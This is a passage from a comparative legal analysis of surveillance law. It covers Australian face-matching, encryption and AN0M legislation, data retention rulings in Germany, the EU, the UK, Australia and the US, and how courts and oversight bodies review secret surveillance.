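Labor won the election of May 2022, and Dreyfus became attorney-general. His department drafted the replacement, which Parliament passed in December 2023. The full text is in the Federal Register of Legislation's *Identity Verification Services Act 2023* (2023), and *Identity Verification Services Bill 2023*, by Hamilton, Nielfi and colleagues, lists what the new version dropped.

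| | 2019 bill | 2023 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for an unknown face | Allowed for law enforcement, national security and "community safety", among other purposes | Allowed only to protect undercover officers, protected witnesses and their associates |
| Other services | Finding people with several licences, testing the accuracy of agencies' records, and general sharing of identity data | None of these |
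| Duties of the agencies and companies using the system | Mostly left to agreements and policies outside the bill | The Act sets out what each agreement must contain, and the department must publish the agreements |
| Checks afterwards | Annual report, and a review within five years | Annual report, yearly assessment by the Information Commissioner, and reviews within two years |

The power is clearly narrower, since police cannot use the national service to identify a suspect or a protester. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Identity Verification Services Act 2023 Annual Report 2024–25*, nobody ran a one-to-many search that year. One agency made about 2.5 million one-to-one face checks. The committee deserves only part of the credit, because its four principles did not require the government to give up face searches for ordinary police work, and Hastie had said the committee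 fully supported the bill's aims. Labor made the largest reduction to the power after it took office.

Under the Act, the head of the agency or an authorised manager, rather than a judge, endorses each one-to-many search, and may do so after a more junior officer has sent the request. Santow called the privacy law on which the Act relies weak and flimsy, though better than nothing. In *Additional Comments by Senator David Shoebridge*, the Greens senator objected that the government had given no reason for rushing the bill. The Act regulates only the national services. Police in the Northern Territory had already loaded about 100,000 images into their own face-matching system and identified around 300 people in the first part of a 2015 trial. The government has begun the two reviews that the Act requires, which will consider, among other things, whether agencies and companies that break their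 agreements should face civil penalties (Attorney-General's Department's *Statutory reviews of the Identity Verification Services Act 2023*).

### The encryption law of 2018

Ten months before it sent back the face-matching bill, the same committee did much less to slow a more powerful law, the Assistance and Access Act 2018. The Act was the government's response to encrypted messages that police could not read. It lets agencies ask technology companies for help, order them to use abilities they already have, or order them to build new ones. No order may force a company to create a "systemic weakness", meaning one that affects a whole class of technology. Companies complained that this limit was unclear.

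The government wanted the powers in place before Christmas. The committee cut its inquiry short and reported on 5 December. The bill passed both houses the next day, the last sitting day of the year, with a long list of amendments that members had only just received. Labor had drafted further changes but dropped them in the Senate. The lower house had already adjourned, so any further amendment would have delayed the bill until February.

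Careful scrutiny came afterwards. In 2020 James Renwick, then the independent monitor of national security legislation, reported that agencies needed the powers. But he recommended that an independent body headed by a retired judge should approve compulsory orders in place of ministers and agency heads. The committee finished its own review in December 2021 and also asked for more safeguards. Ministers and agency heads apparently still issue the orders. The change would have had little effect on police, who have mostly used voluntary requests, but the government had little reason to hurry once agencies had the powers.

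The 2018 law also gave police a new kind of warrant, for remote access to computers. Federal police soon used such warrants in their largest covert operation.

### AN0M

AN0M was an encrypted messaging app, sold on modified phones to people who wanted to hide from the police. The FBI had taken control of it during development. Whenever a user pressed "send", the app made a second copy of the message and sent it to a server that the Australian Federal Police could read. Between October 2018 and June 2021 the police collected about 28 million messages, or almost 30,000 a day.

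Balani's *AN0M in the High Court* (2026) counts 921 phones distributed in Australia, while iTnews' *High Court upholds retrospective legal fix for AN0M surveillance sting* gives 1,650 Australian users out of more than 11,000 worldwide. Australian police charged more than 390 people.

The police had warrants to use surveillance devices and to access computers, but not to intercept communications. An interception warrant generally has to name a particular service or person, which does not suit a platform whose users the police have yet to identify. Two defendants in South Australia, known as CD and TB, argued that copying the messages counted as interception, which would mean that the police had broken the law and the messages were inadmissible. The state's courts ruled that the police had not intercepted anything. On 7 November 2024 the High Court agreed to hear the defendants' appeal.

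A fortnight later, on 21 November, the government introduced the Surveillance Legislation (Confirmation of Application) Bill. Both houses had passed it by 28 November, a day when the Senate approved more than 30 bills. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Surveillance Legislation (Confirmation of Application) Act 2024* (2024) lists 11 warrants by date and reference number. Information obtained under them is "taken for all purposes" never to have been intercepted, and evidence from them is taken never to have been obtained illegally or improperly. The act applies to cases that had already begun, even if this affects people's existing rights. Its stated aim is to support public trust in how surveillance law applies to newer technologies.

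CD and TB then argued that Parliament had usurped the judicial power and damaged the integrity of the courts. All seven High Court judges rejected both arguments on 8 October 2025.

According to Balani, the judges reasoned that Parliament may change the law while a case is pending, and the courts must then apply the law as it stands. The 2024 act changed a rule of evidence by attaching new legal consequences to the fact that police had obtained information under certain warrants. It did not declare anyone guilty or establish any element of an offence, so prosecutors still had to prove their case. It also did not single out named people, since it would apply equally to anyone charged later. The judges relied on *Nicholas v The Queen* (1998), in which the court had upheld a similar law requiring judges to disregard offences that police committed while helping to import drugs in undercover operations.

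Balani objects that the judges looked at the form of the act more than its effect. The messages were so incriminating that admitting them might well settle the verdict, so Parliament can come close to deciding a criminal case as long as it does so through a rule of evidence. The government's position has some merit, though, because its police had acted under warrants, two courts had already found the operation lawful, and a technical loss could have ended hundreds of prosecutions for serious crime. The High Court then cancelled the appeal, so it never decided whether the police had broken the interception law (*CD & Anor v The Commonwealth of Australia*, 2025).

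### What a bill of rights might have changed

A statutory charter would not have saved the defendants' argument. The act's wording is too clear for judges to interpret away, so they could at most have declared a conflict with the charter. In Britain the defendants could then have gone to the Strasbourg court, which requires a state to have compelling reasons for passing a law that influences a pending case to which it is a party. They might have won on that point but still failed to show that using the evidence made their trial unfair. In *Khan v United Kingdom* (2000) the court found that police had violated a suspect's privacy by planting a bug without any statutory basis, but held that using the recording had not made the trial unfair.

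Entrenched rights would have mattered more, because Parliament could have cured a breach of the interception statute but not a breach of the constitution. A Canadian or American judge would still have had to ask whether reading everyone's messages on a platform was a reasonable search. The judge might well have admitted the evidence anyway, because the officers had relied on warrants. Courts in countries with stronger rights protections have reached similar results. In 2021, the English Court of Appeal admitted messages from EncroChat, another encrypted phone network that police had penetrated. Germany's Federal Court of Justice admitted AN0M messages in January 2025.

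A bill of rights would probably have changed the legal argument more than the verdicts. A court would have had to decide whether, and on what conditions, police may run a communications platform and copy everything on it. No Australian court has considered that as a question of rights. The question will matter more as language models take over reading the messages, because 30,000 messages a day will no longer strain a police force.

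### Waldron's argument, tested

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron made the best-known defence of leaving rights to legislatures in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006). He assumes a society with a working democracy and independent courts, in which most people take rights seriously but disagree in good faith about what they require. He sees no reason to think judges settle these disagreements better than legislators, since much of a judgment deals with precedents and the wording of a text, while legislators can argue directly about what is right. He also argues that elections give every citizen an equal say, whereas a court decides by a majority of a few unelected judges.

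Critics usually reply that a majority should not judge its own cause. Waldron answers that any final decision-maker, including a judge, does so in some sense. He also distinguishes the people who vote from the people whose interests are at stake. On many questions of rights the two groups are not the same, so outvoting someone is not the same as oppressing them. He concedes that the argument is weaker where a society is prejudiced against an isolated minority.

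The 2019 report fits his account well. Members from rival parties discussed whether police should be able to identify people at a protest, whereas the judges who reviewed London's cameras in 2026 mostly asked whether the rules were clear. The bill also affected most of the population, as the committee stressed, so the members were deciding about their own voters and themselves.

The people in the other cases had much less political influence. The AN0M defendants were suspected gang members, and the people with ankle monitors were non-citizens who could not vote, many with criminal records. Parliament spent very little time on the laws affecting either group. The encryption law is an exception, because it affected nearly everyone with a phone and Parliament still passed it in a rush.

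Waldron's case for legislatures depends on their deliberating, and he has criticised New Zealand's Parliament for passing laws too quickly. A week in November is too short for deliberation, so haste is a problem for his argument even where no minority is involved. Secrecy is also a problem, because members who do not know how a covert operation works cannot usefully disagree about it. Parliament debated AN0M only after the arrests, when it had to choose between approving what police had done and putting the prosecutions at risk.

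### The proposal for a federal human rights act

A national consultation led by the Jesuit lawyer Frank Brennan recommended a federal human rights act in 2009, but the government declined and instead created the system of compatibility statements and committee review. In 2019 the Human Rights Law Centre's *Parliamentary committee rejects facial recognition bill* welcomed the defeat of the face-matching bill but still called for a charter. In May 2024 the joint committee on human rights also recommended an act, although its opposition members disagreed. Its proposal drew on a model from the Australian Human Rights Commission, under which federal officials would have to respect listed rights and people could sue if they did not, but courts could not strike down statutes. The government has not introduced a bill.

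Under that model the AN0M statute would have remained valid. The act would have more effect on what officials do without clear instructions from Parliament. Smethurst could have argued that keeping the contents of her phone infringed a right to privacy, and the people whose faces federal police ran through Clearview might have been able to bring their own claims instead of relying on a regulator to investigate.

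## Data retention: one surveillance power under each structure

Telephone companies have always kept some record of who called whom for billing. Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia required companies to keep records of everyone's communications so that the police could consult them later. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) secretly collected such records itself. The four governments wanted similar data for similar reasons, so these cases come closest to a matched comparison of the three constitutional structures.

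The records, called traffic data, show which numbers or addresses were in contact, when and for how long, and roughly where a mobile phone was. They don't include what was said, but a month of them can show that someone called a cancer clinic, then a lawyer, and spent most nights at an address that was not their own.

### Germany's first law

The European laws stem from a directive the EU adopted in 2006, after the Madrid and London bombings. It required member states to make companies store traffic and location data for between six months and two years, but largely let each state set its own rules on access. Germany chose six months. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Data retention in its present form is unconstitutional* (2010), police could obtain the data with a judge's order for any considerable offence, or for any offence committed by means of telecommunications. Officials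 who already had an IP address could ask whose it was without a judge's order.

On 2 March 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declared the country's data retention scheme void. Nearly 35,000 people had joined the complaints, the largest such case in German history, according to Hunton Privacy Blog's *German Federal Constitutional Court Declares Implementation of Data Retention Directive Unconstitutional* (2010). The court called the storage a particularly serious interference because the data could be used to profile the contacts and movements of virtually every citizen. But it held that six months of blanket storage could be constitutional, partly because the data stayed scattered among many private companies and the state never held all of it. The statute failed because it lacked sufficiently strict rules on data security, did not define which offences were serious enough to justify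 access, and gave people too little notice and legal protection.

The judges also suggested a limit on the total amount of surveillance. The state may not record everything its citizens do, and once data retention exists, the state has much less room to collect other data without specific grounds. The court does not seem to have struck down a power for exceeding this limit yet.

Parliament took more than five years to pass a replacement, mainly because of coalition politics. Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, the justice minister until 2013, had been one of the complainants and opposed a new law. But in 2012 the European Commission asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose rulings bind member states, to fine Germany more than 315,000 euros a day for failing to implement the directive.

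### The EU court from 2014 to 2020

The Commission's case lost its basis on 8 April 2014, when the CJEU declared the directive invalid in *Digital Rights Ireland*. The directive covered everyone, including people with no connection to crime, and made no exception for lawyers or doctors. It set no objective limits on access to the data and did not require prior authorisation for access.

Many governments kept their national laws. Tele2, a Swedish telecoms company, told its regulator the day after the judgment that it would stop storing the data. The regulator ordered it to continue, and the dispute reached the CJEU together with a British one. In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (21 December 2016), the CJEU held that EU law forbids general and indiscriminate retention of traffic and location data, even to fight serious crime. States may order only targeted retention, for example of data about people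 or places with some link to serious crime. The CJEU treats storage and access as separate interferences, so strict access rules cannot make blanket storage lawful, though the German court had accepted that combination in 2010.

Police forces object to targeted retention because nobody knows in advance whose records an investigation will need, and Estonia has called it technically impractical. The judges had heard such arguments in the court's main retention cases, where about 20 member states explained their operational needs, according to Mildebrath and González Vidal's briefing for the European Parliament, *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (2026).

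The first *La Quadrature du Net* ruling, in October 2020, gave governments part of what they wanted by allowing broader data retention for weightier reasons.

| Reason for storing data | What a state may make companies keep about everyone |
|---|---|
| A genuine and present or foreseeable serious threat to national security | All traffic and location data, for a limited but renewable period, subject to review by a court or independent body |
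| Serious crime | Internet addresses, for a limited period; other traffic and location data only if targeted |
| Any crime | Subscribers' identities and, since 2024, internet addresses under strict technical conditions |

The 2020 ruling also allows a state to make companies run automated analysis on everyone's traffic and location data, but only for national security and only for a limited time. The models must use criteria fixed in advance, which excludes self-learning systems, and a person must check every positive result.

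### Where the EU court relaxed

The second *La Quadrature du Net* ruling, of April 2024, concerned a French agency that pursues people who share copyrighted files. Internet providers temporarily assign each customer an address. If a copyright owner sees an address sharing a film, the agency can ask the provider who had that address at the time. The provider gives a name but no history of what the customer did online. The CJEU accepted general storage of addresses to pursue this ordinary offence if companies keep the different categories of data in watertight separation, so that nobody can combine them into a picture of someone's private life.

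Some scholars call the ruling a turnaround, while others think it applies only to cases like the French one. Marcin Rojszczak, cited by Mildebrath and González Vidal, argues that the court underestimated the ability of authorities to combine data and draw inferences. The objection has merit because software has made linking data much easier. Keeping data separate on a company's servers also does not control what an agency does with a name once it has it.

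Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, has proposed a much larger relaxation. According to the CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he would let states order general storage of all traffic and location data under the same condition of watertight separation, and only as far as strictly necessary. He would still find against the Belgian law at issue, which requires no genuine separation and sometimes lets companies decide what to keep and for how long. His opinion of 3 September does not bind the judges, who were then starting to deliberate.

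### Germany's second law and third attempt

The German law of 2015 closely followed the 2010 judgment. It cut storage to ten weeks for traffic data and four weeks for location data, excluded email, and allowed police to obtain the data only for listed serious offences and with a judge's approval. The Bundestag passed it by 404 votes to 148. Companies were due to comply from July 2017, but SpaceNet, a Munich internet provider, won a provisional ruling that June, and the regulator then stopped enforcing the duty against any company.

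Deutsche Telekom had also sued, and in September 2022 the CJEU ruled on both cases. It held that even ten weeks of traffic data and four weeks of location data can reveal precise details of private life. In August 2023, the Federal Administrative Court found the entire German retention duty incompatible with EU law, according to *Second German Data Retention Finally Buried* (2023). The Constitutional Court contributed little this time, having refused to suspend the law in 2016 and declined to hear the complaints against it in 2023.

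The present federal government proposes a smaller scheme in its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026). Internet providers would keep records for three months of which customer had which public IP address, along with port numbers where several customers share one. They could not store content or the services a customer used, and would have to keep the data separate from other customer records. Prosecutors could also order a company to preserve traffic data connected with a particular offence for three months, and a court could extend that once by up to three more months.

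The bill fits what both courts have allowed. In 2010 the Constitutional Court said that police may identify the holder of a known internet address without a judge's order or a list of offences, if there is an initial suspicion and the person learns of the identification afterwards. Niko Härting of the German Bar Association complained at a committee hearing in October that police could therefore use the data even in cases of insult.

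Three months may also be longer than necessary. In about 66,000 suspected cases involving images of child abuse, the Federal Criminal Police Office calculated that storing data for 14 days would have linked 85% to a connection, and storing it for 26 days would have linked 90%. The Piratenpartei, a small party that opposes the bill, cites these figures in *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026) but acknowledges that they may not hold for other crimes. The detectives' union BDK (2025) supports the bill because an internet address is sometimes the only lead. The Bundestag was still considering the bill in mid-November 2026.

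### The United Kingdom: a law passed in a week

British rules made companies store traffic data for 12 months. The rules were based on the directive, so its annulment left them open to legal challenge. On 10 July 2014 ministers announced an emergency bill, which became the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act a week later. Dozens of public bodies could obtain the data for purposes well beyond serious crime, and in most cases an official of the same body approved the request. The Act was to expire at the end of 2016.

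Two members of Parliament, the Conservative David Davis and Labour's Tom Watson, sued. In July 2015 the High Court held that the Act's main section conflicted with EU law and ordered that it be disapplied from the following March. The government appealed, and the order never took effect. The EU Court of Justice ruled ten days before the Act expired, when Parliament had already passed a successor.

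The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 again allows data to be stored for up to 12 months. It added internet connection records, which show the online services a device has contacted, to the data covered. A senior judge acting as a commissioner must approve each order requiring a company to store data. In April 2018 the High Court found the rules on access faulty because they were not limited to serious crime and did not require a court or independent body to approve requests. But the court did not accept that the storage itself was general and indiscriminate, because ministers had to consider whether each order was necessary and proportionate.

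New regulations followed within months. Police now need approval from an independent office for most requests and, for traffic and location data, must usually be investigating an offence that can carry at least a year in prison. These rules narrowed access by excluding people whose records officials could previously obtain, but companies still store everyone's records. In 2024 Parliament widened one use of the records, letting the intelligence agencies and the National Crime Agency search internet connection records for unidentified people who have used particular services.

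### Australia: two years of storage

Australia's Parliament passed its data retention scheme in March 2015, which requires companies to keep traffic and location data for two years. The intelligence committee that later sent back the face-matching bill made 39 recommendations, which the government accepted. The Act cut the number of agencies with direct access from about 80 to about 20. These agencies need a warrant only to identify a journalist's source. In 2017 the federal police admitted that an officer had obtained a journalist's call records without a warrant. In the scheme's first years, agencies authorised roughly 300,000 disclosures a year.

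The committee reviewed the scheme in 2020 and supported keeping the two-year period. It also wanted to stop local councils and other bodies outside the approved list, which were still getting data through another statute. The government responded in 2023, but Parliament has apparently not passed the main changes. No Australian court has ruled on whether two years of storage is proportionate, because Australia has no federal bill of rights under which to raise the question.

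### The United States: a secret copy

The American programme had no published rule. From 2006, the secret court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance ordered telephone companies to give the NSA daily records of nearly all calls. The government relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act, which covered business records "relevant" to an authorised investigation. The agency kept the records for five years. Analysts could start from a number if they had a reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism, and then follow its contacts for three steps. If each number had been in touch with 100 others, one suspect would lead to a million numbers.

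The NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked one of the court orders, and *The Guardian* published it on 5 June 2013. The order named Verizon, whose customers included the American Civil Liberties Union, so the group could show that the programme affected it. On 7 May 2015 the federal appeals court in New York ruled for the group without deciding whether the programme broke the Fourth Amendment. It held that records of every call could not all be "relevant" to an investigation merely because some might prove useful later. It issued no order to stop the programme, because Congress was about to act.

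Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June, and the USA FREEDOM Act became law the next day, after votes of 338 to 88 in the House and 67 to 32 in the Senate. It ended bulk collection that November. The companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order based on a specific number or similar term to obtain them. In 2018 the agency deleted the records it had collected under this smaller programme after receiving some it had no right to, and it stopped using the programme the following year. The legal authority lapsed in March 2020. Companies still keep records for their own business, and a federal rule requires them to hold billing records for long-distance calls for 18 months, but no statute makes them store everyone's traffic data for the police.

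### The results compared

| Scheme | Access | Main check | Outcome | Today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2008: six months | Judge's order for most uses, no closed list of offences | Constitutional Court, 2010 | Narrowed by the 2015 law | Void |
| Germany, 2015: ten weeks, or four for location | Judge's order, listed serious offences | Companies' lawsuits and the EU court, 2017–2023 | Stopped | Inapplicable; a bill on internet addresses is pending |
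| United Kingdom, 2014 and 2016: up to 12 months | Since 2018 mostly independent approval and a serious-crime limit | Lawsuits under EU law | Access narrowed, storage left alone | In force, widened in 2024 |
| Australia, 2015: two years | About 20 agencies, warrants only for journalists' sources | Committee reviews, 2015 and 2020 | Left alone | In force |
| United States, 2006–2015: five years, held by the NSA | NSA analysts, suspected link to terrorism | Leak, appeal ruling and Congress | Stopped | Ended |

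### Separating the causes

Constitutional structure does not explain these results, because if it did, Germany's Constitutional Court should have ended retention in Germany. The court annulled the first law, but legislators drafted the second to meet its conditions. Without EU law, German companies would probably now be storing ten weeks of traffic data. The court itself therefore shortened the retention period, tightened access and delayed retention by several years, and the delay also depended on a minister who disliked the idea.

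In Britain the EU's Court of Justice made a remedy possible, because the High Court's 2018 order relied on EU law. Under the Human Rights Act the High Court could only have made a declaration, though that might still have led to similar reforms, since most declarations have led to reform. The case in Strasbourg might have ended the same way. In *Škoberne v Slovenia* (2024) the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a blanket retention law, though it had "no doubt" that tracing communications could be of considerable importance to the police.

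Enforcement of the Luxembourg rulings, however, depended on national litigants and courts. France has ordered general retention, citing a continuing threat to national security, and its highest administrative court has accepted this. Italy in effect requires companies to keep traffic data for six years for terrorism and organised crime cases, and its Court of Cassation has found this proportionate. Germany was subject to the same case law, but its companies were willing to sue and its judges were willing to set the statute aside.

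Snowden's leak mattered most in the United States. The European and Australian statutes were public, so opponents could read them and go to court or lobby at once. The American programme ran for seven years under court orders issued without hearing from any opponent. The leak led to both the lawsuit and the debate in Congress. The Fourth Amendment did little, hindered by a 1979 precedent that leaves dialled numbers unprotected.

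Legislatures also passed all the retention laws, with large majorities where members voted in haste. Congress voted the other way in 2015, but the conditions were unusual. An expiry date forced a decision, members knew what the programme did, and a federal oversight board had reported in 2014 that it could find no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. An expiry date alone did not end retention in Britain, where Parliament replaced the 2014 law before it lapsed. The German government has ruled out an expiry date for its new scheme and sees no need for a separate evaluation.

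### Plans for a new EU law

The European Commission is considering a common retention law to replace the annulled directive. It had planned to finish its impact assessment in early 2026 and possibly propose a law by the middle of the year. González Vidal and Mildebrath (2026) explain in *Towards new EU data retention rules* that by July it had not published the assessment, and that reservations from at least one influential member state had made a proposal less certain. No proposal seems to have appeared by early December.

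Most governments want data stored for about a year, and at least six months. Many also want to cover messaging apps, some of which do not collect such data. The Commission's 2011 evaluation of the old directive found that about 70% of the data police requested was no more than three months old and about 90% no more than six, which supports a shorter period. Evidence that retention solves crimes remains thin. A 2026 study of 11 member states from 2000 to 2019 found that crime fell significantly a year or more after retention began. It attributed the fall to deterrence, because people felt watched, and found no comparable effect from arrests. In 2010, the German judges had described the same feeling as a harm to people who had done nothing wrong.

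The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, supports an EU-wide law that strictly follows the CJEU's rulings. It has said that the 2024 judgment on internet addresses cannot justify storing data more revealing than those addresses. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, opposes any new retention duty and wants the Commission to sue states that ignore the existing rulings.

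The member states that answered a Council survey in 2025 agreed that national security should stay outside EU law. If they wrote that exemption into the new law and the existing privacy rules, the CJEU would lose much of its basis for reviewing retention ordered on security grounds, including France's. People could still complain to the European Court of Human Rights, but a national judge could no longer rely on EU law to set the statute aside.

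## Secret surveillance: who can bring a case and who checks in advance

The American Civil Liberties Union could sue over the NSA's telephone records programme because a leaked court order named its phone company. Most people under secret surveillance have no such evidence. A court that requires proof that officials watched the person suing may dismiss the case before it reaches any question of rights, in which case its power to annul statutes hardly matters. Secret powers may still be checked if judges relax the rules on standing or someone independent examines the surveillance before it begins.

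### How much a claimant must prove

In *Klass v Germany* (1978), the leading European case, five German lawyers, including a judge and a prosecutor, challenged a 1968 statute that let officials open letters and tap telephones. The statute excluded review by the courts and did not require officials to tell people afterwards. The European Court of Human Rights heard the complaint even though the German government said it had never monitored any of the five. The court reasoned that if people could complain only after proving surveillance, secrecy would remove the protection of Article 8, so the mere existence of a secret power can make someone a victim. It ruled against the lawyers, however, because it accepted a parliamentary panel and an independent commission as substitutes for judges.

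The court refined the test in 2015. Anyone a surveillance law could affect may complain if their country offers no effective remedy to people who suspect they are being watched. If it does offer one, complainants must show that their personal situation puts them at risk of surveillance. For similar reasons, Germany's Constitutional Court relaxes its own rules on who can complain about covert police powers.

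The US Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). The case concerned section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets agencies obtain the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. The agencies also collect the messages Americans send to those foreigners. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups sued, saying they spoke to likely targets and had begun travelling abroad to avoid using the phone.

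The justices held by five votes to four that the claimants had no standing. Justice Alito wrote that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and that theirs depended on a chain of guesses. The government would have to target their contacts, use section 702 to do it, obtain a court's approval and succeed in intercepting the communications, and the claimants would have to be on the line. They also could not create standing by spending money on precautions. Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought it very likely that the government was intercepting at least some of their calls, given whom they were talking to.

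Alito also argued that if the government had to confirm or deny surveillance whenever someone sued, a terrorist could find out whether he was a target by filing a lawsuit. He thought the power was still open to review, since prosecutors had to notify defendants before using the evidence. It later emerged that prosecutors had not been notifying defendants when evidence derived from section 702 surveillance, and they began to do so only in late 2013.

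### A tribunal that can see the files

The British Investigatory Powers Tribunal addresses Alito's concern that a terrorist could sue to find out whether he is being watched. Anyone can complain to it free of charge about the intelligence agencies, and claimants need only show that they are potentially at risk. In important cases the judges assume the alleged facts are true and hear legal argument in public. They then read the agencies' files in closed session, with an independent lawyer to argue points the claimant cannot. A losing claimant learns only that the tribunal has made no decision in their favour, which may mean that they were not watched or that they were watched lawfully.

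This protects secrets but makes the tribunal hard for outsiders to assess. It first ruled against the intelligence agencies in February 2015, almost 15 years after its creation. It held that the rules under which Britain received intercepted data from the NSA had been unlawful because the public could not know them. The rules had become lawful two months earlier, when the government described them during the case, so the power continued on a clearer legal basis. Claimants could not appeal to an ordinary court until the end of 2018.

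### State secrets and notice afterwards

American claimants who establish standing can still lose to the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, argued that it exchanges so many messages with every part of the world that the NSA must be copying some. An appeals court let the case proceed in 2017 but ended it in 2021 because the government could not defend itself without revealing secrets. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2023. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), a case about an informant in Californian mosques, the Supreme Court held that FISA's procedure for judges to examine surveillance evidence in private does not displace the privilege.

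A duty to notify people when surveillance ends would avoid much of this. Germany has one for domestic interception. Officials may postpone notice for as long as it would endanger the purpose of the surveillance, but a commission must approve long delays. Britain has no general duty, though the commissioner who oversees surveillance can tell people about serious errors that harmed them.

In the United States, notice of surveillance mostly depends on a prosecution. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) lists six criminal proceedings in 2025 in which the government gave notice that it would use certain information obtained under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), up from two in 2024. Section 702 of the Act had 349,823 targets in 2025. Foreign targets would seldom face an American trial, but Americans who wrote to them rarely learn of the surveillance either, as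 Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation noted on Techdirt.

### Approval in advance: the United States

Since individuals can rarely challenge secret surveillance, much depends on whoever approves it beforehand. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has 11 federal judges chosen by the chief justice. An officer prepares an application, which the attorney general must approve. The application names or describes the target, states the facts under oath, and explains how the agency will limit what it keeps about Americans. A judge then decides, without hearing the other side, whether there is probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026).

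Under section 702, by contrast, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify once a year the categories of intelligence they want and the procedures for targeting, storing and searching. The court reviews the procedures and the agencies' record of following them, now with an outside lawyer taking part, and may approve them for up to a year. Analysts then choose the targets. In 2025 individual applications to the court led to electronic surveillance of between 500 and 999 people, fewer than one for every 350 section 702 targets.

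The FBI can demand customer details from banks and phone companies without a judge's approval by issuing a national security letter. It made about 29,000 such requests in 2025, according to figures the Department of Justice (2026) sent to Congress.

### The United Kingdom and Germany

Britain has used a "double lock" since the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. An agency applies to a minister, who must find the warrant proportionate and necessary for a purpose such as national security. A judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge, reviews the minister's reasons before the warrant takes effect. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the chief commissioner to decide. In an urgent case the minister may act alone, and the commissioner reviews the warrant within three working days.

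The act tells commissioners to apply the principles of judicial review. Critics feared this would mean approving anything that was not irrational, but the first chief commissioner, Adrian Fulford, said in 2018 that commissioners would test proportionality themselves. The warrants cover both individual targets and bulk interception.

Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had no comparable check on much of its work abroad until the Constitutional Court ruled in May 2020. Most of the complainants were foreign journalists. The government had treated foreigners abroad as outside the protection of the Basic Law, but the judges held that the privacy of telecommunications and freedom of the press bind German officials wherever they act, even when the people affected are not German.

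The judges accepted bulk surveillance of foreign communications in principle but required a statute to limit the data and purposes, and to protect journalists' sources and lawyers' clients. Because people abroad would almost never learn that the BND had read their messages, and so would rarely sue, the judges demanded strong oversight to compensate. One body had to make binding decisions as a court would. Another had to be able to inspect any part of the process on its own initiative. The BND could not deny either body access by citing promises of secrecy to foreign services.

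The Bundestag responded to the judgment by creating the Independent Control Council, which began work in January 2022. The head of the BND issues an order that states the aim and subject of a bulk operation. Council members, who come from Germany's highest courts, check whether the operation is lawful before it starts, and a separate staff inspects what happens afterwards. For communications of people in Germany, a ministry issues the order and the commission from *Klass* reviews it, normally before officials carry it out. The judgment narrowed the BND's power, because foreign journalists gained new protections, but the BND kept its bulk collection. The intelligence reform that the Bundestag passed in November 2026 may change some of these steps.

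### Two readings of a low refusal rate

The American court's record for 2025 depends on whether one counts final applications or the drafts that the government must submit at least a week earlier. The Justice Department counts final applications. It filed 254, of which 250 sought electronic surveillance, and the court approved all 250, changing the proposed order in eight. The administrative office of the federal courts counts drafts. Of 257 drafts, the court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and refused three outright. Judges therefore refused only about 1% of the drafts outright, but they changed or refused 39% in whole or in part.

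British commissioners refuse very few of the thousands of warrants they review each year. The German Control Council's refusals are hard to compare because it reports to a parliamentary panel that mostly meets in secret.

The judges may approve whatever the agencies want, or the agencies may know the standard and not submit weak cases, much as a ministry drops a bill that its lawyers expect a court to annul. Judge James Boasberg, a former presiding judge of the American court, defended the second explanation in Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies*. He said that about 20% of applications are modified and gave examples of the questions judges ask, such as how the agency knows that the target, and not his wife, will use a computer.

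The modifications support Boasberg, though the figures do not show how many were trivial. The court has also forced the NSA to reduce its surveillance. The NSA used to collect messages that merely mentioned a target. After it reported breaches of its rules to the court, the judges delayed approval, and in 2017 the NSA stopped the practice. Congress has since banned it.

But a judge who hears only one side depends on that side's honesty. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in four successful applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. A later audit found mistakes in nearly every application it sampled. Refusal rates don't show whether the approved applications were accurate, so audits of the underlying files are better evidence of whether advance review works.

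### Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom

After Snowden's disclosures, Big Brother Watch and other groups challenged the British agency GCHQ's interception of internet cables. In May 2021, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held that states may intercept communications in bulk, even without suspecting anyone in particular, if safeguards cover every stage of the process.

The judges divided that process into four stages. An agency first intercepts and briefly stores traffic, then filters it with selectors such as email addresses. Analysts examine what the filters pick out, and the agency finally keeps, uses or shares the results. The interference grows at each stage. National law must define eight matters:

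- the grounds for authorising bulk interception
- the circumstances in which an agency may intercept someone's communications
- the procedure for authorisation
- the procedures for selecting, examining and using the material
- the precautions for sharing it
- limits on how long interception and storage last, and when the agency must delete data
- supervision by an independent authority
- independent review afterwards

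The old British system failed on three points. A minister authorised interception with no independent approval, the applications did not list the categories of selectors, and nobody had to approve selectors linked to a particular person before they were used. The court did not require agencies to notify people. It thought a body like the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints from people who have not been notified, could be a better remedy than one that depends on notification.

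The double lock had already fixed the first defect. In 2023 ministers also required analysts to get independent approval before searching bulk material for journalists' confidential information. This narrowed one use of GCHQ's bulk interception power, which otherwise kept its fuller legal basis.

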